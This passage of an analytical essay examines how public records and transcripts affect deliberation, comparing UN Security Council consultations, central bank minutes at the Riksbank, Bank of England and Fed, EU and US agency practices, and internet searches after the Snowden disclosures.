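| 1994 | 165 | 273 | 1.65 |
| 1997 | 123 | 229 | 1.86 |
| 2006 | 272 | 193 | 0.71 |
| 2018 | 288 | 120 | 0.42 |
| 2019 | 258 | 135 | 0.52 |
| 2023 | 290 | 124 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 303 | 123 | 0.41 |
| 2025 | 255 | 115 | 0.45 |

Critics who say the Security Council has moved behind closed doors are often describing the 1990s. Consultations more than quadrupled between 1988 and 1994 but have since fallen by more than half. Formal meetings are now twice as common as in 1997, and nearly all are public (271 of 290 in 2023).

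The number of sessions can mislead if one kind lasts much longer than the other. Global Policy Forum's *Table and Graph on Number of Security Council* (2008) warned that formal meetings were often just long enough to adopt a resolution, while consultations typically took two or three hours. That had changed by 2021. Monthly figures in *Security Council Statistics* (2022), a table on the website of the United Arab Emirates' UN mission, show that from June to September 2021 the Council held 88 formal meetings lasting 112 hours and 38 consultations lasting 42 hours. The average consultation took little more than an hour, slightly less than the average formal meeting. Schönfeld, Eckhard and colleagues (2019) also found a trend toward longer open debates in *The UN Security Council Debates 1995-2023*, a collection of Council speeches.

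Council members therefore talk more in public than they used to, but they may not do more of their bargaining there. These figures exclude the drafting sessions, phone calls and emails in which members now negotiate most texts. Security Council Report's *SCR Annual Report 2025* noted that the number of meetings fell that year while intense negotiation behind closed doors increased.

### Whether the record drove members out of the chamber

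Researchers can compare Fed meetings from before and after the 1993 discovery of the transcripts. No such comparison is possible for the Security Council, which has published verbatim records of its public meetings since 1946. Because this practice never changed, it can't explain why closed consultations multiplied after 1988 or became rarer after 1994. It might still explain why members who had something to negotiate chose to do it outside the chamber.

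Feuerle attributed the growth of consultations up to the 1980s to détente between the superpowers, the enlargement of the Council, and the establishment of permanent missions in New York, which let diplomats meet on any day. Enlargement plausibly explains why the Council needed a bigger room, but it can't account for any growth in consultations after 1966, when the Council reached its present size. Harrington (2017) notes in *The Working Methods of the United Nations Security Council* that this was the only change in the number of seats.

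The end of the Cold War is a better explanation for the surge. Until then the permanent members could seldom agree, and Reid counts 238 vetoes between 1946 and 1990. The five began to consult one another regularly only in 1987. In 1993 the Council passed 93 resolutions, and between 1990 and early 1999 it authorized thirty peacekeeping missions, compared with eighteen during the whole Cold War. The Council suddenly had much more to negotiate, and supporters of consultations argued that private talks made vetoes less likely and kept members from having to water down their drafts.

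By a crude calculation, the Council's heavier workload would account for nearly three-fifths of the increase in consultations between 1988 and 1994. Formal meetings tripled over that period. If consultations had only kept pace, there would have been 186 of them in 1994 instead of about 273. The rest of the increase reflects a growing preference for consultations. That preference later reversed, though the workload did not shrink. In 2006 the Council held 465 formal meetings and consultations combined, up from 438 in 1994, but 80 fewer of them were consultations.

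Another explanation is that the permanent members prefer consultations because the format and the lack of a record give them an advantage, whether or not they speak more frankly there. The fifteen members in consultations are not formally the Council, which meets only once it has adopted an agenda. Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* found that some permanent members insist strongly on this distinction, partly "as a control mechanism" over what members discuss and when they can decide. Half of the elected members leave every December, and without a record, a newcomer who wants to know what members said about a conflict three years ago may have to ask a permanent member. Reid describes this as an extension of the permanent members' influence.

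### What diplomats say about candor

Diplomats who explain why they prefer closed meetings usually mention the audience. In November 2019 Britain, as president, had to schedule the Council's monthly briefing on Syria's chemical weapons. Members normally heard it in consultations, which only UN officials may brief. Britain wanted to hear from the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an independent body, so it arranged a formal private meeting. *Formal private meeting with OPCW Director-General taps underused Security Council format* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) quotes the British representative, who expected a lot of "playing to the gallery" by some members in the open chamber and doubted that the briefer would give very illuminating answers there. British diplomats had made similar arguments for private meetings on Western Sahara in 1975 and on Iraq and Kuwait in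 1991, when one wanted discussion "away from the glare of immediate publicity".

Stasavage's model of posturing predicts this. But the British were defending their own choice, and their explanation is more flattering than a wish for control. Their example is also more about the audience than the record. The Secretariat made a verbatim record of the 2019 meeting, Syria spoke, and any UN member that asked could sit in the chamber.

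Private meetings therefore allow a rough test of members' motives. If members only wanted to escape publicity, they could hold private meetings, but they seldom do. In 2019 the Council held 135 consultations and 15 private meetings. Thirteen of the private meetings were with countries contributing troops or police to UN missions, and the other two were a briefing by the president of the International Court of Justice and the meeting on Syria.

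Consultations must offer members something that recorded private meetings don't. It could be the absence of even a confidential record, which would matter to a diplomat who fears being quoted by a colleague one day. But consultations also exclude the country under discussion, need no formal agenda and attract less notice. Habit probably matters too. The numbers show that members prefer consultations by a wide margin, but not which of these differences they care about.

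Some evidence suggests that the presence of UN officials can inhibit members even when nobody publishes a record. In the early 1990s Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali stopped attending consultations regularly, partly because he found them "a bit of a bore", and sent Chinmaya Gharekhan as his representative. Gharekhan wrote that members took offense at first but came to accept or even welcome the change, because they could speak more bluntly without the Secretary-General there. In 2010 members decided that too many UN staff were attending, which discouraged spontaneous discussion, so they limited staff attendance to invited briefers and essential aides. Sievers and Daws note that members can also exclude UN officials altogether, and sometimes have.

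The wrap-up session that many Council presidents hold at the end of their month offers a closer comparison, because some sessions are on the record and others are off it. *Ukraine presidency solicits wider inputs for public wrap-up meeting in February 2017* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) describes both formats. In the off-the-record format, known as "Toledo-style", other UN members can ask questions from the floor, but usually only a few Council members speak. In the public format, all fifteen normally make statements and nobody asks questions. Off-the-record sessions also draw more people, partly because there is no other way to follow them. Presidents choose the format, so those who want a lively exchange may be the ones who hold informal sessions. Still, the difference resembles the change at the FOMC, where members asked fewer questions and gave longer speeches after 1993.

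The pandemic showed that members also value a public stage. From March 2020 the Council met by video, and members could not agree whether these sessions counted as formal meetings, so the sessions had no official verbatim records, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods in Hard Times* (2023). Although members could have continued in private, they moved from closed to webcast sessions and by May were holding open debates online.

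The public record therefore appears to have played a modest part in the move to closed consultations. It didn't set the timing, which followed world politics and the Council's workload. But diplomats have said for decades that they can't negotiate in front of an audience, and their behavior is consistent with this. It is harder to say whether a record sealed for years would have the same effect, because the Council has never tried one.

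### When consultations became formal too

Consultations soon became more formal. The president came to chair them, and every member was expected to attend. In 1993 the UN Journal, the organization's daily program, began to announce them. Presidents also started briefing other UN members on the Council's business, a practice that Reid's *Informal Consultations* traces to a British initiative in 1995. Diplomats from countries outside the Council, then 170 of the UN's 185 members, waited in a lounge by the consultations room to ask what had happened. The answers they got depended on whom they asked, and the 131 missions with fewer than ten diplomats could not always spare anyone to wait.

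Reid argues that these changes pushed the real decisions into still smaller groups. Some were "Groups of Friends", countries with a particular interest in a conflict, which often met before or during consultations of the whole. Others were contact groups, which also helped carry out decisions. In 1998 the Contact Group on the former Yugoslavia, made up of a few permanent members and two other European states, drew up the detailed demands that the envoy Richard Holbrooke took to the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic. The Council resolution behind these demands was vaguely worded. Reid concludes that opening consultations further might lead to even more secret "informal informals".

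If Reid is right, each time outsiders learn more about a meeting, members start settling things before it begins. The evidence is mostly what diplomats said, along with the order of events. Nobody counted these groups' meetings, so it's impossible to show that they became more frequent as consultations became more formal. Governments also had other reasons to use the groups. A handful of interested governments can settle details faster than fifteen can, and Germany and Italy could take part in a contact group without holding a Council seat.

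Members have also created new meeting formats to include people who are excluded from consultations. The table shows what these formats offered in 2023, when the UN counted the meetings of each kind.

| Format | Who can take part | Number in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public meeting | The Council, with other states and briefers it invites | 271 |
| Private meeting | The Council, with other states and briefers it invites | 19 |
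| Consultations of the whole | The Council and UN briefers | 124 |
| Informal interactive dialogue | The Council, with affected states and outside briefers it invites | 6 |
| Arria-formula meeting | Whomever the organizing members invite | 22 |

An informal interactive dialogue lets members question a government directly without a published record. The UN Journal and the Council's program of work do not list these dialogues, so they are even less visible than consultations. But the Council held only seven in 2019, six in 2023 and eight in 2025. The United Nations described the 2025 figure as a substantive increase on 2024, but the Council can't have moved much of its business into eight meetings a year.

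Arria-formula meetings have instead become more public. Global Policy Forum's *Arria Formula and Other UN Proceedings* traces them to Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador in 1992, who wanted members to hear from aid groups, experts and ordinary people. They are not Council meetings, so a few members can hold one without the agreement of the rest. They used to be closed, but since 2016 most have been open to the public, and some have been broadcast. Members who cannot get a subject onto the formal agenda can use these meetings to discuss it in public. Reid's chain is therefore not inevitable, because members sometimes want more publicity than the Council will give them.

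### Pressure from states outside the room

Countries outside the Council have complained about consultations for more than thirty years. Those that supplied peacekeepers had the strongest case, and in 1994, after a proposal from Argentina and New Zealand, Council members began to meet them regularly to discuss peacekeeping mandates. That November, France called for fuller public debate, and by the end of the year the Council had promised to meet more often in public. But by 1997 the number of formal meetings had fallen by a quarter, and the number of consultations by only a sixth. Reid thinks the main reason for the decline was the withdrawal of UN peacekeepers from the former Yugoslavia, which left the Council with less to do.

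In December 1997 the ten elected members proposed a more thorough change. They wanted the Council to meet in public at any stage of considering a subject and to hold debates open to all UN members before any important decision. They also wanted it to hold private formal sessions with official written records instead of working mainly through consultations. These sessions would have kept the discussion closed, but the permanent members would no longer have been the only ones with a history of it. Private meetings are rare today, which suggests that this last proposal had little lasting effect.

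Harrington identifies three periods of interest in reform. During the first, in the mid-1990s, Michael Wood, a lawyer then at the British Foreign Office, wrote an often-cited article about the Council's working methods. Interest revived after a UN summit in 2005, when Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland formed the "Small Five". They put a draft resolution on working methods to the General Assembly in 2006, but the Assembly never voted on it. In 2013 a larger coalition, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group, took up the cause.

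The Council has preferred to change its practices through notes from its president, which supplement the rules of procedure without amending them. In 2006, with Japan leading the work, it gathered many of these notes into one document, S/2006/507. New versions in 2010, 2017 and December 2024 kept the number, so diplomats call them all Note 507. Because the formal rules do not mention consultations, this note is the only written guidance on how to run them.

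Note 507 does not always favor openness. The 2024 version repeats the limit on staff in the consultations room, which members introduced to protect their discussion. It also suggests that whoever drafts the introduction to the Council's annual report might first hold an informal exchange with other UN members. Russia, which was responsible for the introduction to the 2024 report, helped organize such an exchange, according to the United Nations' *Informal consultation of Member States and Observers of the General Assembly*.

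Outsiders are still not satisfied. In November 2025 the Council held an open debate on its working methods, which the UN recorded verbatim as S/PV.10043. Thompson, who runs the research organization Security Council Report, told members that even small procedural shifts could affect the Council's ability to act (*Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson*, 2025). Her topics included informal meeting formats and the choice of the next Secretary-General.

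The General Assembly returned to the subject in June 2026, when it discussed the Council's report for 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report* recorded that Ecuador, speaking for the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group, asked for more information about closed consultations. Myanmar's representative objected to private meetings on his country, saying they hid the situation from the public while "de facto vetoes" paralyzed the Council.

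### Divided votes in public

Consultations were supposed to produce agreement before members entered the chamber, and in the 1990s they mostly did. Members have since become less willing to hide their divisions. Of the 53 resolutions the Council adopted in 2012, 49 (92 percent) were unanimous, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*. The share was 83 percent in 2018 and 61 percent in 2025.

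Members also argue about procedure in public more often. Procedural votes decide questions like whether to discuss a subject or let someone speak, and members who have talked beforehand can usually avoid them. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts five in the first decade of the century, thirteen in the second and fifteen between 2020 and August 2025, eight of them in 2024. The Council held 153 between 1946 and 1989, about three and a half a year. Security Council Report links procedural votes to strained relations among the permanent members.

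Unrecorded talks can therefore help governments find a compromise, but only if they want one. Something similar happened when the Fed's governors began dissenting again in 2024. A public vote that is certain to fail can still please an audience elsewhere, as with Miran's repeated dissents.

Recent attempts to make permanent members answer for their vetoes may have given them a new reason to block decisions in private. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The effect was modest at first. Permanent members kept using the veto, and the Council sent the Assembly six special reports on vetoes in 2023. By 2025 vetoes had fallen to their lowest level since 2021, and fewer drafts had failed. Members may have disagreed less, or sponsors may have dropped drafts they knew a permanent member would block, which diplomats call a "hidden veto".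 A hidden veto leaves no vote to record and triggers no debate, so the number of vetoes does not show which explanation is right.

### Ten secret ballots in 2026

The choice of a new Secretary-General in 2026 shows how secret an unrecorded process is. The Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, and that candidate needs nine Council votes and no veto. Members first test the candidates in straw polls, marking each one "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". The candidates learn their results through the countries that nominated them. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), the Council tells the Assembly's president only that a poll took place and does not publish the results.

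The results of the secret straw polls came out anyway. The Council held the first poll on 30 July, and *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (Massoud, 2026) reported the same day that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had received the most votes. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gave figures for that poll and the next two, and credited the leaked September results to 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign group. Grynspan had ten favorable votes in July, seven in August and nine in September.

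In the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used red ballots for the first time, to show whether a candidate faced a possible veto. Each of the three leading candidates received two red ballots marked "discourage". Two diplomats passed on the results but asked for anonymity "because the poll was private", according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). On 20 November, Goldberg's *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026) reproduced a full table of that day's results, which the news site PassBlue had already posted.

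The leaks seem to have been accurate. After the tenth poll, on 30 November, Xinhua and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) both reported that Grynspan had eleven votes to encourage and four to discourage, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes to encourage, but only one permanent member opposed her, down from three ten days earlier. From the leaks, candidates and their backers could judge roughly how close they were to winning, and newspapers could cover the selection as a race.

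But they did not reveal how each country voted. The public got a tally of opinion without names, much as it does from the FOMC's minutes. On 4 December, with less than a month of António Guterres's term left, the Council still had no agreed candidate, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, was talking about contingency plans. A permanent member can mark a red ballot against Grynspan without explaining or admitting it, whereas one that vetoes a resolution can expect a debate in the General Assembly.

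## What happened when other bodies opened their records

In June 2007 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, added members' names to the minutes it already published of its interest-rate meetings, a change that neither the Fed nor the Security Council has tried. For years the minutes had used phrases such as "one member considered" and "another member agreed". Because the public could already read the arguments, any change in how members spoke should come mainly from their being identified.

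### Sweden adds the names

Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, compared 59 sets of anonymous Riksbank minutes, starting in February 2000, with 66 sets that named the speakers, ending in April 2018. The Riksbank published its minutes about ten days after each meeting, so investors could use a member's words to guess how that member would vote at the next one.

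In Alan Blinder's terms, the Riksbank's board is individualistic, while Greenspan's FOMC was collegial. The board's six members each voted for the rate they wanted, the majority won, and nobody expected unanimity. FOMC members argued behind closed doors, settled on a group decision and then defended it.

The estimates below control for members' experience, the number of economics professors on the board, the financial crisis, uncertainty about economic policy and a long dispute over whether the bank should raise rates to restrain financial excesses.

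| Per meeting | Average, all years | Estimated change after names |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the minutes | 6,626 | +2,388 |
| Separate contributions | 16.7 | −13.5 |
| Members' references to their own earlier views | 0.8 | +0.4 (weakly significant) |
| Similarity to the previous meeting (0 to 1) | 0.78 | +0.21 |
| Votes against the majority | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Like FOMC members after 1993, the Swedes spoke less often but for longer, and they cited more figures and research. The researchers, two of whom work at the Riksbank, conclude that the meetings became less interactive and more scripted.

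The drop in contributions is probably smaller than the table's estimate. A simple count fell by 4.5 per meeting, from 18.3 before the change to 13.8 after it. The estimate is three times as large because, in the researchers' equation, an extra professor and the long dispute would otherwise have pushed the number up. The researchers also had to count differently in the two periods, starting a new contribution at a phrase like "one member" in the anonymous minutes and at a title and full name in the named ones. Staff wrote the minutes, so some of the change may come from how they wrote them.

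Four months before it added names, the Riksbank had begun publishing a forecast of its own interest rate, which gave members something new to discuss. The researchers therefore deleted every sentence that mentioned the rate or its future path, along with the sentences on either side, and got much the same results. They could not repeat the comparison of newcomers with veterans, because the minutes did not name speakers before June 2007. They trained a program to recognize speakers in the named minutes, but even its best version, which was right more than 80 percent of the time, seemed too unreliable to use on the anonymous ones.

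### Stubbornness or care

Publishing names might also make people reluctant to change their minds. Apel and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people who had to write down a first estimate made less accurate final ones, because they neglected new information. Letting others see the first estimate did not make this worse, so the experiment gives little reason to think that publishing names would add to the reluctance.

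People who knew the Riksbank disagreed about the effects of publishing its deliberations. Charles Goodhart and Jean-Charles Rochet, who evaluated its policy for the Swedish parliament in 2011, thought the meetings had become "something of a spectator sport" and could deepen splits in the board. Martin Flodén, a member for eleven years, said named minutes made it harder to switch position without a good reason. He suspected this was mostly beneficial because it made policy a little more predictable.

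Apel and colleagues used the votes to decide between these views. Dissent should have risen if members were digging in and fallen if they were thinking harder before changing their minds. It fell, which favors Flodén's view. But dissent would also fall if members were hiding their doubts, so the test cannot distinguish careful thought from conformity. The researchers report little evidence of conformity and would not expect much in a committee where dissent is normal. The estimated fall also halved and was no longer significant when they left out one member, who had argued at great length during the dispute over financial excesses.

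The loss of back-and-forth at the final meeting may not have hurt the Riksbank much, because members did most of their arguing earlier. About two weeks before each decision they spent a day or two with the staff, who presented a forecast and a proposal while a colleague played devil's advocate. A smaller group then discussed the interest rate, and each member gave a view. In a confidential survey published in 2010, present and former members said they rarely arrived at the final meeting unsure how to vote, and very rarely changed their minds there.

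This looks like displacement, but Apel and colleagues do not say that the preparatory meetings began because of the names, and a board that shares a building with its staff would probably hold them anyway. The meetings also differ from Greenspan's private visits to governors because every member takes part. The chair and deputy chair of the council that oversees the bank for parliament may also attend. Since 2016 the Riksbank's minutes have included a short summary of the preparatory discussions.

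### The Bank of England leaves one day unrecorded

The Bank of England chose which part of its discussion to make public. Its Monetary Policy Committee used to record its meetings and delete the recordings after using them to check the minutes. This came out in March 2014, when Andrew Tyrie, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the Bank did not publish transcripts as the Fed did. The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, asked Kevin Warsh, who had been a Fed governor, to review the matter.

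Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, noted a "striking resemblance" to the events of 1993 in Washington. He listened to recordings of the committee and interviewed everyone who had served on it since 2007. He found that members spent the first day of a meeting testing ideas, interrupting each other and dropping hypotheses that did not hold up, while on the second day each explained how he or she would vote.

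Warsh recommended transcribing the second day and publishing the transcript after five to ten years. Members had nearly finished deliberating by the second day, so he thought the risk of inhibiting them was manageable. He wanted no recording or transcript of the first day, because publication could have a "chilling effect" on the discussion that good decisions depended on. The public would still learn something about the first day from fuller minutes, which would set out the competing explanations and how much weight members gave them.

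He reasoned that openness should serve good decisions, clear communication, accountability and history, and that these aims conflict only if a central bank tries to meet them all at once. Investors need the decision and the reasons immediately. Judging whether members were right takes years, and historians can wait longer still. He conceded there was no precise way to set the delay, and suggested considering the length of business cycles and of members' terms.

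The Bank of England (2014) accepted the recommendations the day it published the review. It chose an eight-year delay, starting with the March 2015 meeting, and said it would release the staff papers behind each decision at the same time. It went further than Warsh by deciding to publish the minutes together with the decision from August 2015, instead of two weeks later. To do that, staff presumably have to draft most of the minutes before members vote, which leaves little room for members to change their minds on the last day.

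The arrangement gives members an authorized place to talk freely with everyone present, so they don't have to seek out colleagues one at a time. But outsiders can't check whether it works, because the first day is never recorded. Warsh based his case on his own listening and interviews and on academic research, including work by Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey. According to LSE, the review used her work to resist calls for transcribing every discussion. On an LSE blog, she praised the review as a rare methodical argument for limiting transparency. The Centre for Macroeconomics, which surveyed British economists about the plans, mentioned criticism from Goodhart and especially from Barry Eichengreen and Petra Geraats.

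The Bank has since moved closer to Sweden's practice. Apel and colleagues report that its minutes have included statements by individual members since November 2025. The Czech National Bank has named members in its minutes since February 2020, and the researchers know of no other central bank that does.

### European ministers and their committees

National ministers amend and adopt EU laws in the Council of the European Union, often called the Council of Ministers. The Council began to publish its votes on legislation in the 1990s, and since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, ministers have had to debate and vote on draft laws in public.

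David Stasavage, who developed his model of posturing through his work on international bargaining, described two ways governments can limit what such openness reveals. Ministers can present a united front, so that published votes show few of their earlier disagreements. They can also leave the bargaining to subsidiary committees, where ambassadors and national officials work through each draft law before it reaches the ministers, who approve many items without discussion. In 2018 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that the Council did not systematically record which governments had taken which positions in these committees.

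It is hard to blame published votes for EU ministers' reliance on committees, because the committees existed before votes were published. The ambassadors' committee dates from the 1950s. Ministers visit Brussels for a day or two at a time and cannot settle the details of a technical law themselves. The Security Council's closed consultations are a better comparison, because they also suited members for reasons other than the lack of a record.

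### Commissioners who may not meet

The US Congress tried to prevent private deliberation with the Sunshine Act, whose open-meeting rules cover federal agencies headed by several members, such as the Federal Communications Commission. A "meeting" includes any discussion of agency business among enough members to take a decision. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, two members may talk privately, but a third may not join them. Where two members make a quorum, no two members can discuss a pending decision in private.

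Members found ways to decide without meeting. They sent their assistants to relay positions to one another, and they used notation voting, in which staff circulate a proposal and each member votes on it separately in writing. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded in 1984 that the Act had made these agencies less collegial, and a committee it set up took up the same problem again in 1995.

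The evidence consists mainly of what commissioners and their staff told investigators, and both groups would have liked more privacy. But the Act made it risky for three commissioners to have lunch together, while two assistants were still free to do so. The law therefore probably did stop many private gatherings, and the exchanges that replaced them were worse, because a message passed through two assistants leaves out most of what a commissioner might learn by questioning a colleague directly.

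### Bankers on their own phones

People may use unrecorded channels even when doing so is plainly illegal, as shown by the fines that American regulators imposed on financial firms from 2021. Securities firms must keep their employees' business messages for years so that regulators can inspect them. Firms recorded their own email and phone systems and forbade staff to do business elsewhere, but many employees still used WhatsApp, text messages and personal email for business.

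In December 2021 JPMorgan paid $200 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that it had failed to keep work messages employees sent on personal devices. In September 2022 the SEC fined sixteen firms a total of $1.1 billion, and the CFTC fined mostly the same banking groups another $710 million. The SEC found that the practice was pervasive at all sixteen firms and included supervisors and senior executives, some of whom were responsible for enforcing the rules. It also found that JPMorgan had often not searched employees' personal devices when answering requests for documents in other investigations, so the missing messages may have weakened those cases.

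These records were never meant for the public, and many employees were probably just replying to clients who texted them, with nothing to hide. This suggests that convenience alone is enough to move people off the record, which makes the case more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep serious business on it. The ban failed while firms had no easy way to see what was on private phones and the managers who should have enforced it were in the same chats.

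### The Fed under Warsh

Since becoming Fed chair in May 2026, Warsh has so far changed what the committee announces and how often it votes, but not its records of discussion. The best-known change is the much shorter statement he introduced in June. Rugaber reported that Warsh, like many economists, thinks financial markets have become too dependent on the Fed's guidance.

On 28 October 2026, Chairman Warsh announced that the committee would still meet eight times in 2027 but would devote one meeting to broad strategy, with no vote on interest rates or policy statement expected (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He expects two such meetings in 2028, leaving six for setting rates. He argued that the committee needs to reserve "time and space" to think about big, longer-term questions. The tentative calendar that the Federal Reserve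 (2026) published on 12 November schedules the strategy session for 26 and 27 October 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026).

He had earlier given the Bank of England similar advice, to vote eight times a year instead of twelve and to separate open-ended discussion from the day of decision. But he did not say in his October remarks whether the strategy sessions would have minutes or a transcript. If they have both, he will have changed only the agenda, but if they have neither, the Fed will have formally adopted an unrecorded first day like London's, and historians will lose the discussion in which members are most likely to say something new.

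Former officials worry about a different combination, fewer votes and less explanation. *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (Raw Story, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report in which William English, who used to run the Fed's monetary affairs division, said that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter". Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, said that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices. Most current officials seem to support the new calendar, partly because evenly spaced meetings would give them more data before each vote.

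Saying less in public could also lead officials to talk more privately. In Vissing-Jorgensen's account, officials leak because they want to change what investors expect. If the statement no longer hints at the next move and the next vote is two months away, an anonymous talk with a journalist or a newsletter becomes more valuable to both the official and the writer. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and a committee that promises less also gives officials fewer promises to undermine.

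The Federal Reserve still publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting, and *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, October 27-28, 2026* (2026) came out on 18 November. Members also still dissent. The committee approved the October statement by ten votes to two, according to Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). By early December the Fed had announced no change to the five-year rule for transcripts, but one could come soon because Warsh's task forces are due to report by the end of the year.

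### When discussion moves

Only the Swedish study uses numbers to compare the same body before and after a change. The other cases are weaker evidence that opening records changes behavior, but together they cover a wider range of arrangements than the Fed and the Security Council.

| Body | What outsiders can read | Where people talked more freely | Who was included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riksbank | Named minutes after about ten days | Preparatory meetings | All members, with staff |
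| Bank of England | Minutes at once, transcript of the decision day after eight years | The unrecorded first day | All members |
| EU Council | Votes and public debates on laws | Committees of officials | All governments |
| Sunshine Act agencies | Open meetings | Pairs of members, talks between assistants | Fewer than a quorum at a time |
| Financial firms | Nothing, but regulators can demand messages | Personal phones | Whoever was in the chat |

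How easily members can talk privately seems to matter more than anything about the record itself. The Riksbank's members work in one building, as the Fed's governors do, and would talk between meetings under any rule. Bankers could phone each other. In such cases, publishing the formal discussion will mostly affect what people say in it. In the 1990s, the Reserve Bank presidents were spread over twelve cities and had fewer chances to talk privately, so a rule that moved discussion out of the meeting would have hurt them most.

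The form private discussion takes depends on how many people must agree. A chair who needs a handful of votes can collect them one by one. Fifteen or twenty-seven governments cannot do that for every text, so they need regular meetings with a set room and timetable. Outsiders can notice these meetings more easily, and members can more easily demand a place in them. Large bodies may therefore move as much discussion off the record as small ones do, while excluding fewer of their own members from it.

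Banning private contact works only where somebody can see it. Commissioners avoid gathering in threes because others would see them and a court could question any decision that resulted. Messages on personal phones went unnoticed for years despite a much clearer prohibition. Even a ban that people obey can do harm if it replaces the most useful conversations with poorer substitutes, as the Sunshine Act seems to have done. The Bank of England and the Riksbank accept that members need to talk and have arranged for all of them to be present when they do.

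A long delay before publication does less to protect spontaneity than its supporters hoped. Members took fewer and longer turns both at the Riksbank, which published their words in ten days, and at the FOMC, which waited at least five years. The comparison is rough because the committees differ in many other ways. Delay does seem to change what members use the record for. Riksbank members could use the minutes to tell investors how they were likely to vote next, which may be why they began referring to their own earlier views. FOMC members don't have that reason, because their transcripts come out years later.

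The strongest evidence concerns the effect of naming speakers, because the Riksbank's meetings became more scripted when it started naming them and changed little else. But the FOMC's minutes leave names out, so readers cannot hold any one member to an argument. The Bank of England names members when it publishes their final positions, but not when it reports the questions and half-formed ideas that led to them. This approach may suit a body that wants members to ask naive questions and still answer for their decisions, provided it can separate the exploratory discussion from the final positions.

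## How people ask questions when the questions may be read

A speech to colleagues sets out a view that the speaker has chosen to defend, but a question to an advisor reveals what the asker does not know and, often, what he or she is thinking of doing. People usually keep these things private. For example, a finance minister who asks how to close the banks for a week reveals that a closure may be coming soon.

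Committee members have to attend and talk, so readers of the record can see when they go quiet, as FOMC members did when they asked 29 percent fewer questions in policy discussions after 1993. Someone typing into a search engine or a chatbot is usually alone. If they decide not to ask, ask more vaguely or ask somewhere else, the record doesn't show the question they would have asked, and no colleague notices. Researchers have to infer the missing questions from totals, and for that they need a moment when many people learned at once that somebody might be reading.

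### Google searches after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from nine American technology companies, including Google. As at the Fed in 1993, the collection had gone on for years before the public learned of it.

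Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used this surprise to find out whether people then searched differently. They took 282 search terms from three places: a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, a list of embarrassing subjects drawn up by volunteers, and Google's 50 most popular searches of 2013. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, a friend and others. The researchers then collected weekly search volumes for 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, and estimated an equation of this form:

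search volume = term's usual level + country's usual level + level that week + β × sensitivity × after 6 June

β measures how much more the sensitive terms fell than the others. Anything that raised or lowered all searches in a given week drops out.

Google publishes search volume only as an index from 0 to 100, which averaged 13.3 in this sample. The table compares terms rated above average for trouble against all other terms.

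| Change in the index after the disclosures | All 11 countries | United States | Other ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms likely to cause trouble with the government | −2.1 | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Terms likely to cause trouble with a friend | −0.4 | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.5 |

Americans cut back on searches that might interest the government but not on searches that might embarrass them in front of friends. That makes sense if they had the NSA in mind as the reader, since it was unlikely to tell their friends what they searched for. People in other countries cut back on both kinds of search.

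The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Marthews and Tucker describe the fall in government-sensitive searches as roughly 10 percent, though a fall of two index points from an average of 13.3 would be about 15 percent. Tucker's summary of an earlier version, published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes 2014), put the American fall at about 5 percent. When people on Twitter claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

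Tucker, a professor at MIT's business school, had expected to find no effect. Her coauthor, Alex Marthews, runs a privacy campaign and had expected one, so readers may want to know how well the finding holds up. The same comparison for 2012, with an imaginary disclosure in early June, showed no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Comparing only the five weeks before and after the disclosures gave almost the same result for the United States as using the full year.

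Marthews and Tucker's check on news coverage is weaker than it looks. They controlled for the number of stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, and their estimates did not change at all. But that number is the same for every search term in a given country and week, while β compares search terms with one another, so adding it could hardly have changed the result, even if news coverage affected searches.

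The index also doesn't show where the missing searches went. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew after June 2013 but still had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of the year. Few people switched altogether. But sensitive searches are a tiny share of all searches, so some of the missing ones could have moved to DuckDuckGo. In other cases, people could have talked to someone instead of searching.

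### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

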